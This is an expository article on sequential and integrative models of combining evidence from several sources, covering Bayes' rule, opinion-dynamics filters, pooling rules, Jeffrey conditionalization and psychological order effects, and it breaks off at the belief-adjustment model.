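# Sequential and Integrative Models of Combining Evidence from Several Sources

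## The two models and the situations they describe

Sequential and integrative models describe two ways a person might change a belief when several sources address the same question. In the sequential model, the person revises the belief after each source, and the revised belief is the starting point for the next. In the integrative model, the person first combines the information from all the sources and then revises the belief once. The distinction comes from opinion dynamics, where researchers simulate how opinions shift in a population. Psychologists and economists study much the same problem with experiments.

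Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass, and a resident wants to know whether it would cut traffic in the centre. On Monday a national news programme reports that it would. On Tuesday a local station interviews an engineer who doubts it. On Wednesday a third programme leans towards saying it would. The resident's opinion may well shift slightly after each programme. Now suppose the resident misses all three and on Thursday sits down with three friends, each of whom saw a different programme and describes it. The resident hears the same reports, but within minutes of one another, and can compare the engineer's doubts with the national story. The three friends also have views of their own.

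### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Both models treat belief as a matter of degree. In the simplest case that degree is a probability, as when the resident thinks it 60 per cent likely that the bypass would cut traffic. Calculations with evidence are often easier in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning.

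The belief a person has before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the belief the person has afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, connects the three:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Only this ratio determines how far the evidence moves a belief. Evidence with a probability of 60 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 20 per cent if it is false therefore has the same effect as evidence with probabilities of 6 and 2 per cent.

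Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, gives an example in which invented people read a study about climate change. The study is three times as consistent with the claim that humans are the main cause as with its denial, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Daphne starts with odds of 0.5 to 1 in favour of the claim (33 per cent) and ends at 1.5 to 1 (60 per cent). Donny goes from 2 to 1 (67 per cent) to 6 to 1 (86 per cent), and Rita from 0.01 to 1 (about 1 per cent) to 0.03 to 1 (about 3 per cent). All three give the study the same weight, but Daphne now thinks the claim is probably true, while Rita still thinks it is almost certainly false.

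Many questions have more than two answers, and a belief is then a probability distribution over the possible positions. Bayes' rule applies to each position in turn. Suppose the resident gives a probability of 50 per cent to being against the bypass as the right position, 30 per cent to neutrality and 20 per cent to being in favour. The resident then receives a report whose likelihoods under the three positions are in the ratio 1:2:4. Multiplying gives 50, 60 and 80, and rescaling these to add up to 100 gives a posterior of 26, 32 and 42 per cent. On a continuous scale, a curve replaces the three numbers, but the operation is the same.

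### Messages, filters and the two formulas

Pawel Sobkowicz compared the two procedures in 2017, in the first draft of a paper published in a journal in 2018 as *Opinion Dynamics Model Based on Cognitive Biases of Complex Agents*. The paper describes a computer model in which an opinion is a number θ (theta) between −1 and +1. Each simulated person, or agent, has a belief X(θ, t), a curve whose height shows how much credence the agent gives each position at time t. A narrow curve means a firm opinion, and a broad one means an uncertain or tolerant opinion. A source's message, S(θ), is a curve on the same scale. It can be flat, as in an extreme form of "balanced" news that gives every position equal support. It can also peak at the true value, or lean to one side as partisan news does.

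Sobkowicz put a filter, F, between the message and the belief, an idea he took from Kahan. Kahan pointed out that Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. Someone convinced that humans are not changing the climate might read a contrary report from the US National Academy of Sciences, conclude that its members have no expertise on the subject, and give the report no weight. This is confirmation bias, in which a person's existing belief determines how much weight they give the evidence. In politically motivated reasoning, the person's group determines the weight instead. Kahan describes an experiment in which members of the public judged whether highly credentialed scientists were experts on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Their judgments depended heavily on whether the position the experimenters had attributed to the scientist matched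 the prevailing one in the participant's own cultural group.

The agent multiplies the message by the filter to get the filtered likelihood, FL, and updates on FL instead of the raw message. Because a filter at full strength can be too strong, Sobkowicz mixes the filter, F, with a flat curve, U. The working filter is fF + (1 − f)U, where f, between 0 and 1, sets the filter's strength. For confirmation bias, F is the agent's current belief. For the resident with beliefs of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, an f of 1 turns the report's 1 : 2 : 4 into a filtered likelihood of 50 : 60 : 80, and the posterior is 42, 31 and 27 per cent. The report therefore raises the biased resident's belief in favour from 20 to 27 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for an unbiased resident. With f at 0.2, the biased resident's belief in favour rises to 39 per cent.

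With several sources there are several filtered likelihoods, and the agent may filter each source differently. The two models part company over what happens next. In the sequential model the agent multiplies the belief by the filtered likelihood of source i, and then multiplies the result by that of source k:

X(θ, t+1) ∝ X(θ, t) × FL(Sᵢ, θ)

X(θ, t+2) ∝ X(θ, t+1) × FL(Sₖ, θ)

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling, so that the total is 1". In the integrative model the agent first adds the filtered likelihoods together, each with a weight W, and then multiplies once:

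FL(TOT) = Wᵢ FL(Sᵢ) + Wₖ FL(Sₖ)

X(θ, t+1) ∝ X(θ, t) × FL(TOT)

The resident with three reports multiplies three times under the sequential model and forms two intermediate opinions along the way. Under the integrative model, the resident computes a weighted sum of three terms and multiplies only once, without forming an intermediate opinion. The two models generally lead to different final beliefs.

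The two models also differ in how they make one source matter more than another. In the sequential model, a source matters more if it appears more often in the chain. If the national programme carries a likelihood ratio of 3 and the resident watches it twice, the odds rise ninefold. By Bayesian standards this is questionable, because a repeated source should count again only if it adds something new. Ron and Rose, two more of Kahan's invented readers, already knew the climate study when the experimenter handed it to them, so they correctly gave it a likelihood ratio of 1 the second time. Weighting by frequency may still be a good description of people who find a claim more convincing each time they hear it.

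In the integrative model, a source's weight represents its importance relative to the other sources present. It cannot represent the total amount of evidence, because the agent rescales the result and only the ratios between weights matter. Weights of 2 and 1 give the same result as 20 and 10, and when there is only one source, its weight has no effect.

### Which model for which situation

Sobkowicz matched the sequential model to sources that a person meets separately, such as news broadcasts, and the integrative model to sources that are present together, as when a group discusses the news. A viewer on Monday evening has only one report and an existing opinion to combine. At the table on Thursday, several accounts are available at once, and it seems artificial to suppose that the resident deals with one completely before noticing the next.

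Because encounters are separate in this model, an agent's certainty can also change between them. An agent that lets a message pass without processing it may become less certain, with its belief curve widening around the same average. Sobkowicz attributes this to many small encounters with other views, each too weak to shift the opinion but together enough to weaken the agent's certainty. This can happen between sources when the agent updates on them one at a time, but not when it combines them in a single update.

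He wrote that people meet information sources "in some cases acting alone, in others - combined", so a simulation can mix the two kinds of update. For example, the resident might watch Monday's programme alone and then hear about the other two from friends, which would produce one ordinary update followed by one weighted update.

The journal version drops the contrast between sequential and integrative processing, along with the weighted formula, and keeps only the update on one source. Sobkowicz now calls the framework "quasi-Bayesian" and "not Bayesian in a strict sense", because a filter may come from outside influences or from fixed biases. The agents do not communicate, and he leaves conflicting sources to future work. The simulations in both versions expose agents repeatedly to one unchanging source, so he never simulated the integrative formula with two sources or a chain of different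 sources. The contrast is therefore an untested suggestion from a draft, though it is precise enough to test.

### Four things that the contrast runs together

Three broadcasts on three evenings differ from a conversation among friends in at least four respects, and the arithmetic is only one of them.

Presentation format is whether messages arrive together or one after another, regardless of what the person then does with them. Three newspaper reports side by side on a table are simultaneous, even though the reader is alone. The reader can look from one to another and compare them, which may be called co-presence. A discussion among friends is simultaneous if the evening is taken as a whole, but the friends speak in turn, so a listener could update after each speaker. This is awkward for Sobkowicz's matching of models to situations.

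The effect of format is easiest to isolate in experiments with known probabilities. In *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, Agranov and Reshidi (2026) gave participants signals of known accuracy about which of two states was true, such as whether a project was a failure or a success. Some participants received two signals at once and others received them in sequence. The underlying problem and its correct answer were the same either way, so any difference in the answers comes from how people handle the format. Persuasion experiments that change the order or grouping of messages also vary the format, as do survey experiments that spread political messages over days or weeks, although there the correct answer is usually unknown and forgetting can also affect the answers.

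Response mode refers to when people are asked for a judgment, either after every item (step-by-step) or only after the last (end-of-sequence). A pollster who telephones the resident each night might create the intermediate opinions that the sequential model assumes. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments on how auditors revise beliefs. Order made no significant difference when all the evidence pointed the same way. With mixed evidence, one experiment found that order mattered only when the auditors answered step by step, while another found that it mattered in both modes. Response mode can therefore change the result by itself, though not reliably. A study that compares "sequential" with "integrative" judgment by asking one group three questions and the other group one has varied response mode instead of the difference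 it set out to test.

The combination rule is the arithmetic used to combine the evidence, such as multiplying or averaging likelihoods. In a simulation the modeller sets the rule and can change it, but in an experiment the researcher has to infer it from the answers. The format in which evidence is presented does not determine the rule. For example, a viewer could keep notes for three evenings and weigh them together on Thursday, which would apply an integrative rule to a sequential format.

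Some evidence suggests that people want to revisit earlier evidence. An agent in the sequential model carries forward only the latest posterior and has no further use for the evidence behind it. The economist Sarnoff calls this property prior sufficiency, and distinguishes it from order independence, the property that the same signals lead to the same belief in any order. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather rely on their current belief or go back over past signals when new information came in, and 68 per cent preferred to go back. This preference does not prove that people combine evidence by a different rule, but it fits poorly with the sequential model.

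Whether a model involves other people is also a separate question from whether it is sequential or integrative. Martins (2018), in *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates*, gives a recipe for building opinion models in which another person's statement counts as evidence, with a likelihood like any other. The modeller specifies who meets whom, and how often, in a separate step at the end. One of the models Martins reviews is social and has a sequential rule. In it, an agent sees which of two options a neighbour prefers and assumes that neighbours pick the better one with a fixed probability a, greater than one half. The agent multiplies its odds in favour of an option by a/(1 − a) for each neighbour who prefers it, and divides them by the same factor for each neighbour who prefers the other. If a is 75 per cent, the factor is 3, the same as for Kahan's climate study.

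Experiments on testimony and advice use the same separation. They can give a participant statements from several people without any conversation, and so vary the number of sources or how the statements arrive while the participant is alone. Studies of group discussion vary the company a person is in, but they cannot easily vary only that, because people who discuss the news also hear it again, in a different order, from friends who have already chosen which parts to repeat.

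## When the two models give the same answer and when they do not

Three reports on three evenings lead an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same belief as the same three reports on one evening. The proof is short. Let X(θ) be the prior, and let L₁(θ) and L₂(θ) be the likelihoods of two reports. A person who updates on the first report and then on the second arrives at

X(θ) × L₁(θ)/Z₁ × L₂(θ)/Z₂

Here Z₁ and Z₂ rescale the belief at each step. Each is a single number that applies to every position θ, so neither affects how any two positions compare. The final belief is X × L₁ × L₂, rescaled. Reversing the reports gives X × L₂ × L₁, which is the same product. A person who first multiplies L₁ by L₂ and then updates once on the product also gets the same result.

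Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, gives an example in which the prior is that 25 per cent of the birds in an area are robins, 33 per cent crows, 25 per cent sparrows and 17 per cent woodpeckers. One year's count is 200 robins, 150 crows, 50 sparrows and 100 woodpeckers, and the next year's is 100, 150, 100 and 50. Multiplying the prior by the first count and rescaling gives 39, 39, 10 and 13 per cent, and the second count changes this to 34, 51, 9 and 6. If the second count is used first, the intermediate belief is different (23, 46, 23 and 8 per cent), but the final one is the same. Jacobs suggests storing evidence for Bayesian updating as a multiset, a collection that records how many times each item occurs but not in what order.

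The proof assumes that each report has a definite likelihood that does not depend on the person's current belief. The reports need not be independent. If two programmes drew on the same press release, the likelihood of the second report is its probability given both the hypothesis and the first report. The probability of hearing both reports is the same whichever comes first, so the final belief still does not depend on their order.

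Timing alone therefore does not change an ideal reasoner's answer. Sobkowicz's two models give different answers because the sequential model multiplies likelihoods and the integrative model adds them.

### Multiplying and averaging

Suppose the resident starts with an even prior on whether the bypass would cut traffic, and hears two independent reports that it would. Each report has a likelihood of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the resident's belief rises to 0.94. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.8 and 0.2 again, so the belief is 0.80, the same as after one report. A third such report raises the belief to 0.98 under multiplication but leaves it at 0.80 under averaging, where it would remain even after twenty reports.

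A report that favours neither side also affects the two models' answers differently. If the resident hears one report of (0.8, 0.2) and one of (0.5, 0.5), multiplying gives 0.80, as it should, since the second report contains no evidence. Averaging with equal weights gives 0.65. Under the integrative model, a friend who has no evidence pulls the answer towards 0.5 unless the resident gives that friend a weight of zero.

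The cases of exact agreement are few. Take two sources with likelihoods (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b) and equal weights. Multiplying yields a likelihood ratio of ab/[(1 − a)(1 − b)], and averaging yields (a + b)/(2 − a − b). Setting these equal and simplifying gives

(1 − a − b)(a + b − 2ab) = 0

The two models give the same answer only when a + b = 1, so that the reports cancel, or when both reports are certain of the same answer. For example, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) leave the resident at 0.5 under either model. The agreement between cancelling reports depends on there being just two hypotheses. With three positions and reports of 1 : 2 : 4 and 4 : 2 : 1, multiplying gives 4 : 4 : 4, but averaging gives 5 : 4 : 5, which slightly favours the two outer positions.

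On a continuous scale, the two models can produce beliefs with different shapes. For example, an agent with a flat prior might receive two messages on Sobkowicz's scale from −1 to +1, both bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, one centred on −0.5 and the other on +0.5. Multiplying the curves gives a single peak at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14, narrower than either message. Averaging them gives two peaks, near −0.5 and +0.5, with a trough between them only 9 per cent as high. (Averaging would also give one peak if the centres were no more than two standard deviations apart.) The agent that multiplies becomes confident of a compromise that both sources thought improbable, while the agent that averages thinks one of the sources is probably about right but doesn't know which.

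Either conclusion can be reasonable. If both sources are noisy measurements of the same thing, the compromise is correct. If the agent instead believes that exactly one source is informative, and that the other's message would be equally probable whatever the truth, Bayes' rule gives the integrative formula. This is a weighted sum in which each weight is the probability that the corresponding source is the informative one. The formula is wrong when several independent sources are all informative.

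### The scale of a likelihood

A sum of likelihoods depends on their size as well as their ratio. Averaging (0.8, 0.2) with (0.2, 0.8) gives a belief of 0.5, and so does multiplying them. If the second source's likelihoods are instead (0.02, 0.08), their ratio is still 1 to 4, so the evidence is the same and multiplying still gives 0.5. But averaging now gives (0.41, 0.14), or a belief of 0.75.

This could easily happen in practice. An engineer's prediction that traffic will rise by exactly 3 per cent is improbable on either hypothesis because it is so specific, while a statement that only expresses doubts is more probable. If the resident added raw likelihoods, the more precise engineer would have less influence on the total.

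The remedy is to divide each source's likelihoods by their total before weighting them, so that (0.02, 0.08) becomes (0.2, 0.8). These normalised likelihoods are the beliefs that someone with an even prior would hold after seeing that source alone. The scale of a source's likelihoods then no longer changes its effective weight.

Normalisation matters more when messages are filtered. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of a claim and applies a full-strength confirmation filter, multiplying each message by the current belief. A message of (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.72, 0.02), with a total of 0.74, while (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.18, 0.08), with a total of 0.26. Without normalisation, the source that agrees with the agent has almost three times the influence of the one that disagrees before the modeller has assigned any weights, which adds an unintended confirmation bias to the one already produced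 by the filter.

Normalising has a drawback too, because the total depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Suppose the resident is considering whether the bypass would cut traffic or leave it unchanged, and then adds the possibility that it would increase traffic. One report has likelihoods of 0.8 for a cut, 0.2 for no change and 0 for an increase, and another has 0.2, 0.8 and 1. With only the first two possibilities, the average favours neither. With all three, normalising reduces the second report's likelihoods to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the average favours a cut over no change by 3 to 2. Multiplication keeps those two possibilities level whatever else is on the list.

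### Weights as coefficients and weights as exponents

Statisticians face much the same choice when they merge several people's probabilities into one. In linear pooling, the weights are coefficients in a sum, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, define it. In logarithmic pooling, the weights are exponents in a product. Applied to two normalised likelihoods, the rules are

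linear: W₁L₁ + W₂L₂

logarithmic: L₁^W₁ × L₂^W₂

A source that occurs n times in a sequence multiplies the belief by L each time, or by Lⁿ in total, so repetition acts as a weight of n in the exponent. If a report of (0.8, 0.2) occurs three times and one of (0.2, 0.8) occurs once, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16, which is a belief of 0.94. Averaging the two reports with weights of 3 and 1 instead gives a belief of 0.65.

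Repetition alone gives only whole-number exponents. In Sobkowicz's simulation model, however, an agent processes each encounter with probability p and otherwise ignores it. With perfect memory and no filter, n encounters with a source then give an average exponent of pn, which can be a fraction.

Plain multiplication and averaging differ in two ways, and logarithmic pooling with exponents of one half helps separate these differences. All results below start from an even or flat prior.

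| Combination rule | (0.8, 0.2) twice | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) | Bell curves at −0.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying (exponents of 1) | 0.94 | 0.80 | One peak at 0, standard deviation 0.14 |
| Logarithmic pooling (exponents of ½) | 0.80 | 0.67 | One peak at 0, standard deviation 0.20 |
| Linear pooling (coefficients of ½) | 0.80 | 0.65 | Two peaks, near −0.5 and +0.5 |

A second agreeing report adds no confidence when the weights sum to 1, whether the weights are coefficients on likelihoods that are added or exponents on likelihoods that are multiplied. An experimenter who finds that people's confidence stays at 0.80 after two agreeing reports therefore cannot conclude that people add likelihoods, because they may be multiplying likelihoods weakened by such exponents. The two peaks, however, do come from adding likelihoods instead of multiplying them.

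Gordienko and colleagues give a principled argument for linear pooling. They require that the group's probability for a claim depend only on the members' probabilities for that claim, and that the group be certain of anything that all members could be certain of. They prove that only a weighted average meets both requirements, unless the claims are few or form a simple chain of implications. Logarithmic pooling fails the first requirement because rescaling makes the pooled probability of one position depend on the probabilities of all the others. It is less clear whether a group should want this requirement, since evidence for one position is often evidence against another.

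People can also average their estimates while multiplying their likelihoods. In *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016) study people who apply Bayes' rule correctly the first time they hear from their neighbours and repeat that calculation mechanically afterwards. If the neighbours report full beliefs over a finite list of possibilities, the calculation is a product. If they report single estimates of a quantity, it can be a weighted average, as in DeGroot's (1974) standard model of opinion change. The weighted average requires conditions such as uninformative priors and a balance between the precision of the neighbours' observations.

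The bell curves at −0.5 and +0.5 show how both can be true. Their product peaks at 0, the average of the two centres. If the second source were twice as precise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the peak would move to +0.3, a weighted average in which that source counts four times as much as the first. Someone who reports the midpoint of two estimates may therefore be following the sequential model, which multiplies the curves, rather than the integrative model, which averages them.

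Mechanically repeating the product leads to what Rahimian and Jadbabaie describe as overconfidence. Suppose two friends have even priors, and each has independent evidence favoring the same one of two alternatives by 0.8 to 0.2. When they share their beliefs and multiply them, both correctly reach 0.94 for that alternative. If they do this again, both reach 0.996, although neither has learned anything new. In the long run, people in the model reject all but the most probable alternatives, however little evidence they started with.

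### Updating before or after pooling

When the members of a group learn something new together, they can each update and then pool their beliefs, or pool first and then update the group's belief. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both procedures give the same result.

Linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities, usually gives a different result depending on whether the members update before or after averaging. Suppose one member gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, and both then see a report with a likelihood ratio of 4. Updating first takes them to 0.97 and 0.80, which average 0.89. Averaging first gives 0.70, and updating on the report then gives 0.90. The gap is small here, but it means the group's belief depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

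Logarithmic pooling with exponents of one half gives the same answer whether the two members pool their odds before or after updating on the report. Their initial odds are 9 and 1, which have a geometric average of 3, and the report multiplies this by 4 to give 12. If the members update first, their odds are 36 and 4, whose geometric average is also 12.

Plain multiplication fails the test, because multiplying the updated beliefs gives 36 × 4 = 144, while multiplying first and then updating gives 9 × 4 = 36. The members saw the same report, so multiplying their updated beliefs counts it twice. Exponents should sum to 1 when people share all the new evidence, and full exponents are suitable when each person has separate evidence. In a real discussion, people usually have some shared evidence and some of their own.

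Gordienko and colleagues identify a special case in which linear pooling gives the same answer whether members update before or after pooling. It does so when all members already agree on the probability of what they are about to learn. In their example, three people all think it 70 per cent likely that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that the strain is real, the average probability that the country needs new policies becomes 67 per cent in either order.

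### Rules that survive any division of the evidence

An updating rule is divisible if one update on a combined signal always leads to the same belief as a series of updates on its parts. Bayes' rule is divisible, but so are other rules, and *Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2019) sets out to find them all.

Cripps illustrates the problem with a signal that can be −1, 0 or +1. For example, the three probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in one state of the world and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the other. The pair −1 and +1 then has a probability of 0.04 in either state, so it is not evidence for either one. But a person who updates on each signal separately, using a rule that is not divisible, may still change their belief. Over a long enough sequence, the person can come to treat worthless evidence as very strong.

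Under one rule with this defect, from the economists Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, a person moves only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the person starts at 0.5 and moves halfway at each update. Two separate signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise the belief to 0.65 and then to 0.77, but one combined signal with a ratio of 16 raises it only to 0.72. The rule also produces a small recency effect. When two equally strong signals conflict, the belief ends at 0.48 if the favourable one comes first and at 0.52 if it comes second.

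Cripps imposes three conditions besides divisibility. Uninformative evidence must leave beliefs unchanged, the names of the signals must not matter, and, from at least one starting belief, every other belief must be reachable by exactly one strength of evidence. The rules that meet all four conditions share one structure:

1. Convert the prior into a "shadow prior" by some fixed one-to-one function F.
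2. Update the shadow prior by Bayes' rule.
3. Convert the result back by reversing F.

Suppose F squares the odds. A person with odds of 3 has shadow odds of 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises these to 36, and taking the square root gives odds of 6. The person has reacted as if the likelihood ratio were 2, the square root of 4, and will do so however the evidence arrives. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) calls divisible rules "essentially" Bayesian for this reason.

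In the squared-odds example, changing the beliefs and then changing them back is equivalent to raising the likelihood to a power. Cripps proves that no other way of reweighting likelihoods keeps a rule divisible. People can therefore react too weakly or too strongly to all evidence without showing any order effect. A rule that swaps the probabilities of two hypotheses before updating and swaps them back afterwards is also divisible, even though it makes evidence for either hypothesis increase belief in the other.

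The integrative model is not divisible, meaning that its answer depends on how the reports are grouped into conversations. Three reports of (0.8, 0.2) give 0.80 if the resident hears them all in one conversation, 0.94 if two come in one conversation and the third in another, and 0.98 if each comes separately. Reversing the order of the conversations does not change the result, because the model multiplies between updates.

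Averaging can also be made consistent by giving each signal a fixed weight. In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) require the belief from two sets of signals together to be a weighted average of the beliefs from each set alone. If both sets must also have some influence, and the beliefs are varied enough, each signal must have a weight that does not depend on which other signals are present.

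Suppose three equally weighted signals would by themselves produce beliefs of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6. A person who hears the two 0.8 signals first holds a belief of 0.8. To reach 0.6 after the third, they must remember that this belief rests on two signals and give the new one a weight of one third. Someone who forgets this and gives it a weight of one half ends at 0.5. Because the current belief alone does not determine how much weight the next signal should get, this kind of averaging lacks what Sarnoff calls prior sufficiency.

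Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi extend the rule to people who find recent signals more credible. If the belief must stay the same when all the signals are moved back in time by the same amount, each signal's weight must shrink by a constant factor per period. For example, if the weight halves each day, signals of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 on successive days give a belief of 0.46, while 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.71. The rule is consistent, and timing affects the belief because the person has chosen to give recent signals more weight.

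### Filters that depend on the current belief

The proof at the start of the section fails if a report's likelihood depends on what the person already believes, as it does with Sobkowicz's confirmation filter. With a strength of one half, the filter is 0.5X + 0.5U, where X is the current belief and U is a flat distribution.

The two models give different answers when an agent with an even prior receives (0.8, 0.2) and then (0.2, 0.8). In the sequential model, the filter is flat at first, so the first message takes full effect and the belief becomes 0.8. The filter is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 for the claim and 0.35 against it. It turns the second message into (0.13, 0.28), a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 4. Updating gives 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.104 for the claim and 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056 against it, so the final belief is 0.65. The reverse order gives 0.35. In the integrative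 model, both messages pass through the same flat filter, and the belief stays at 0.5.

This is a primacy effect. The two messages cancel as evidence, so only the filter on the second message moves the final belief away from 0.5. An agent's first message counts once as evidence and again as part of the filter for every later message. With a filter of strength f, the final belief is 0.5 + 0.3f when the favourable message comes first, so even a weak filter of 0.2 leaves it at 0.56.

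The integrative model removes the order effect but not the bias. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.7. The sequential model gives 0.90 if the favourable message comes first and 0.77 if it comes second. The integrative model, with normalised likelihoods, gives 0.75 in either order, so two messages that cancel still strengthen the agent's initial belief.

A filter for politically motivated reasoning is another fixed multiplier as long as the agent's beliefs about its group's views do not change, so order does not matter. Sobkowicz also describes an availability filter, which favours whatever is fresh in the mind, and suggests giving it the shape of the last message. If the prior is even, the belief after one message has the same shape as the message, so this filter also produces 0.65 and 0.35. An experiment with two messages and an even prior could not distinguish it from confirmation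 bias.

The loss of certainty that Sobkowicz allows between encounters has the opposite effect, giving the later message more weight. In the example with bell curves at −0.5 and +0.5, if the agent's belief widens after the first message from a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 around the same centre, the second message pulls the peak to +0.3 instead of 0. Reversing the messages puts the peak at −0.3. This recency effect would grow with the gap between messages if the belief kept widening. An agent with both a confirmation filter and fading certainty could show primacy, recency or neither, depending on which of the two was stronger.

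### Evidence without a fixed likelihood

In all of these cases each message has a likelihood, even if a filter then distorts it, but sometimes a person has no likelihood to start from. Suppose the resident half-hears a broadcast through a wall and ends up 70 per cent confident that the council's traffic study was favourable. The resident cannot say exactly what the broadcast was, let alone how probable it would have been under each hypothesis.

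The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditionalization. The experience sets a new probability, c, for some claim E, and the person keeps the same conditional probabilities as before:

new P(A) = c × P(A given E) + (1 − c) × P(A given not E)

If the resident thinks the bypass is 90 per cent likely to cut traffic given a favourable study, and 30 per cent likely otherwise, the resident's new belief is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. When c is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning on E.

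Order can matter a great deal. If a second muffled broadcast sets the probability of a favourable study to 30 per cent, the belief about traffic falls to 0.48. In the reverse order it ends at 0.72, because the last experience always overrides the first. Order can matter even when the experiences concern different claims. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* corrects an example of Jeffrey's in which four outcomes have probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. One experience sets the chance of outcome 1 or 2 to 50 per cent, and another sets the chance of outcome 1 or 4 to 50 per cent. The chance of outcome 1 or 2 ends at 49 per cent if the experience that sets it comes first, and at 50 per cent if that experience comes second. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that two such updates give the same result in either order only if neither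 would change the probabilities that the other sets.

Wagner thinks that critics of the rule misidentify the evidence when they assume that the same experience must produce the same new probability in either order. As Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in the 1950s, a new probability reflects what the person knew before as well as the new experience. The resident's 70 per cent, for example, reflects both earlier knowledge and the broadcast. In 1978 Hartry Field separated the new evidence from the old by using the ratio of new odds to old odds.

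If the resident began at 50 per cent, the first broadcast multiplied the odds of a favourable study by 7/3. The second took the odds from 7/3 to 3/7, which means multiplying them by 9/49. If the order were reversed, the factor of 9/49 would take the resident from 50 to 16 per cent, and the factor of 7/3 would then raise the figure to 30. The result is 30 per cent in either order because the rule again multiplies the odds by fixed numbers.

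Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's factors cannot represent experiences. If one glance at something multiplies the odds by 7/3, five identical glances would take a person from 50 to nearly 99 per cent. Wagner answers by giving up the link between factors and physical stimuli, so that a factor represents only what the person learns. If the person learns nothing new from a repeated glance, its factor is 1, as it was for the climate study when Kahan's Ron and Rose reread it. This answers Garber but makes the rule harder to use, because the person must first know how much is new.

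In an Alignment Forum discussion, Demski describes a similar way of restating uncertain evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls virtual evidence. A classical Bayesian will ask where the figure of 70 per cent came from. With virtual evidence, the person instead treats the experience as an observation with known likelihoods and doesn't have to put that observation into words. Demski considers this equivalent to Jeffrey's approach but more practical. A defender of Jeffrey can reply to the classical Bayesian that ordinary observations also have to come from somewhere.

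In *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, Zhao considers information that also lacks a likelihood, such as the statement "event A is at least as likely as event B". Zhao requires that order make no difference when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict one another. This requirement is much weaker than Cripps's divisibility.

Another defence of Jeffrey's rule accepts that order matters. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argues that when two updates fail to commute, reversing the order of the new probabilities does not simply reverse the order of the experiences behind them. A broadcast that lowers the resident's confidence from 70 to 30 per cent must be more discouraging than one that lowers it from 50 to 30. The two orders therefore contain different evidence, and there is no reason to expect the same final belief.

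Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that if Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are not the kind of thing that Bayesian evidence should be. Cassell concludes that the rule is defective, either because its inputs do not commute or because it commutes inputs of the wrong kind. This objection is strong against Jeffrey's rule as a complete theory of learning, since a final probability is a poor description of what someone has learned. It is weaker against Field's version, whose inputs are factors that do commute, though that version still needs an account of where the factors come from.

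The same question arises for news reports, which do not have stated likelihoods. A viewer can take the engineer's doubts as a reply to the national programme only after hearing the programme. If two viewers hear the reports in different orders and reach different beliefs, one of them may have reasoned badly, or the same broadcasts may have given them different evidence.

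## Psychological theories of why order and timing matter

People's beliefs often depend on the order in which they receive evidence. In *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012), Trueblood and Busemeyer describe a study in which 315 physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection. Their average estimate was 0.67 when they knew only her complaint. Some physicians then read her medical history and the findings of a physical examination, which raised their average estimate to 0.78, and then her laboratory results, which lowered it to 0.51. The others read the laboratory results first, which lowered their average estimate to 0.44, and then the history and examination findings, which raised it to 0.59.

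For a single physician with these average beliefs, the history and examination would multiply the odds of infection by about 1.7, and the laboratory results would multiply them by about 0.39. Bayes' rule would then give a final estimate of 0.58 in either order. The physicians who read the laboratory results last ended well below that. Several theories explain why, but they differ in when they predict order effects.

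### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known of these theories in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from an anchor, which is the current belief, and adjusts it for the next piece of evidence. The adjusted belief then becomes the new anchor:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

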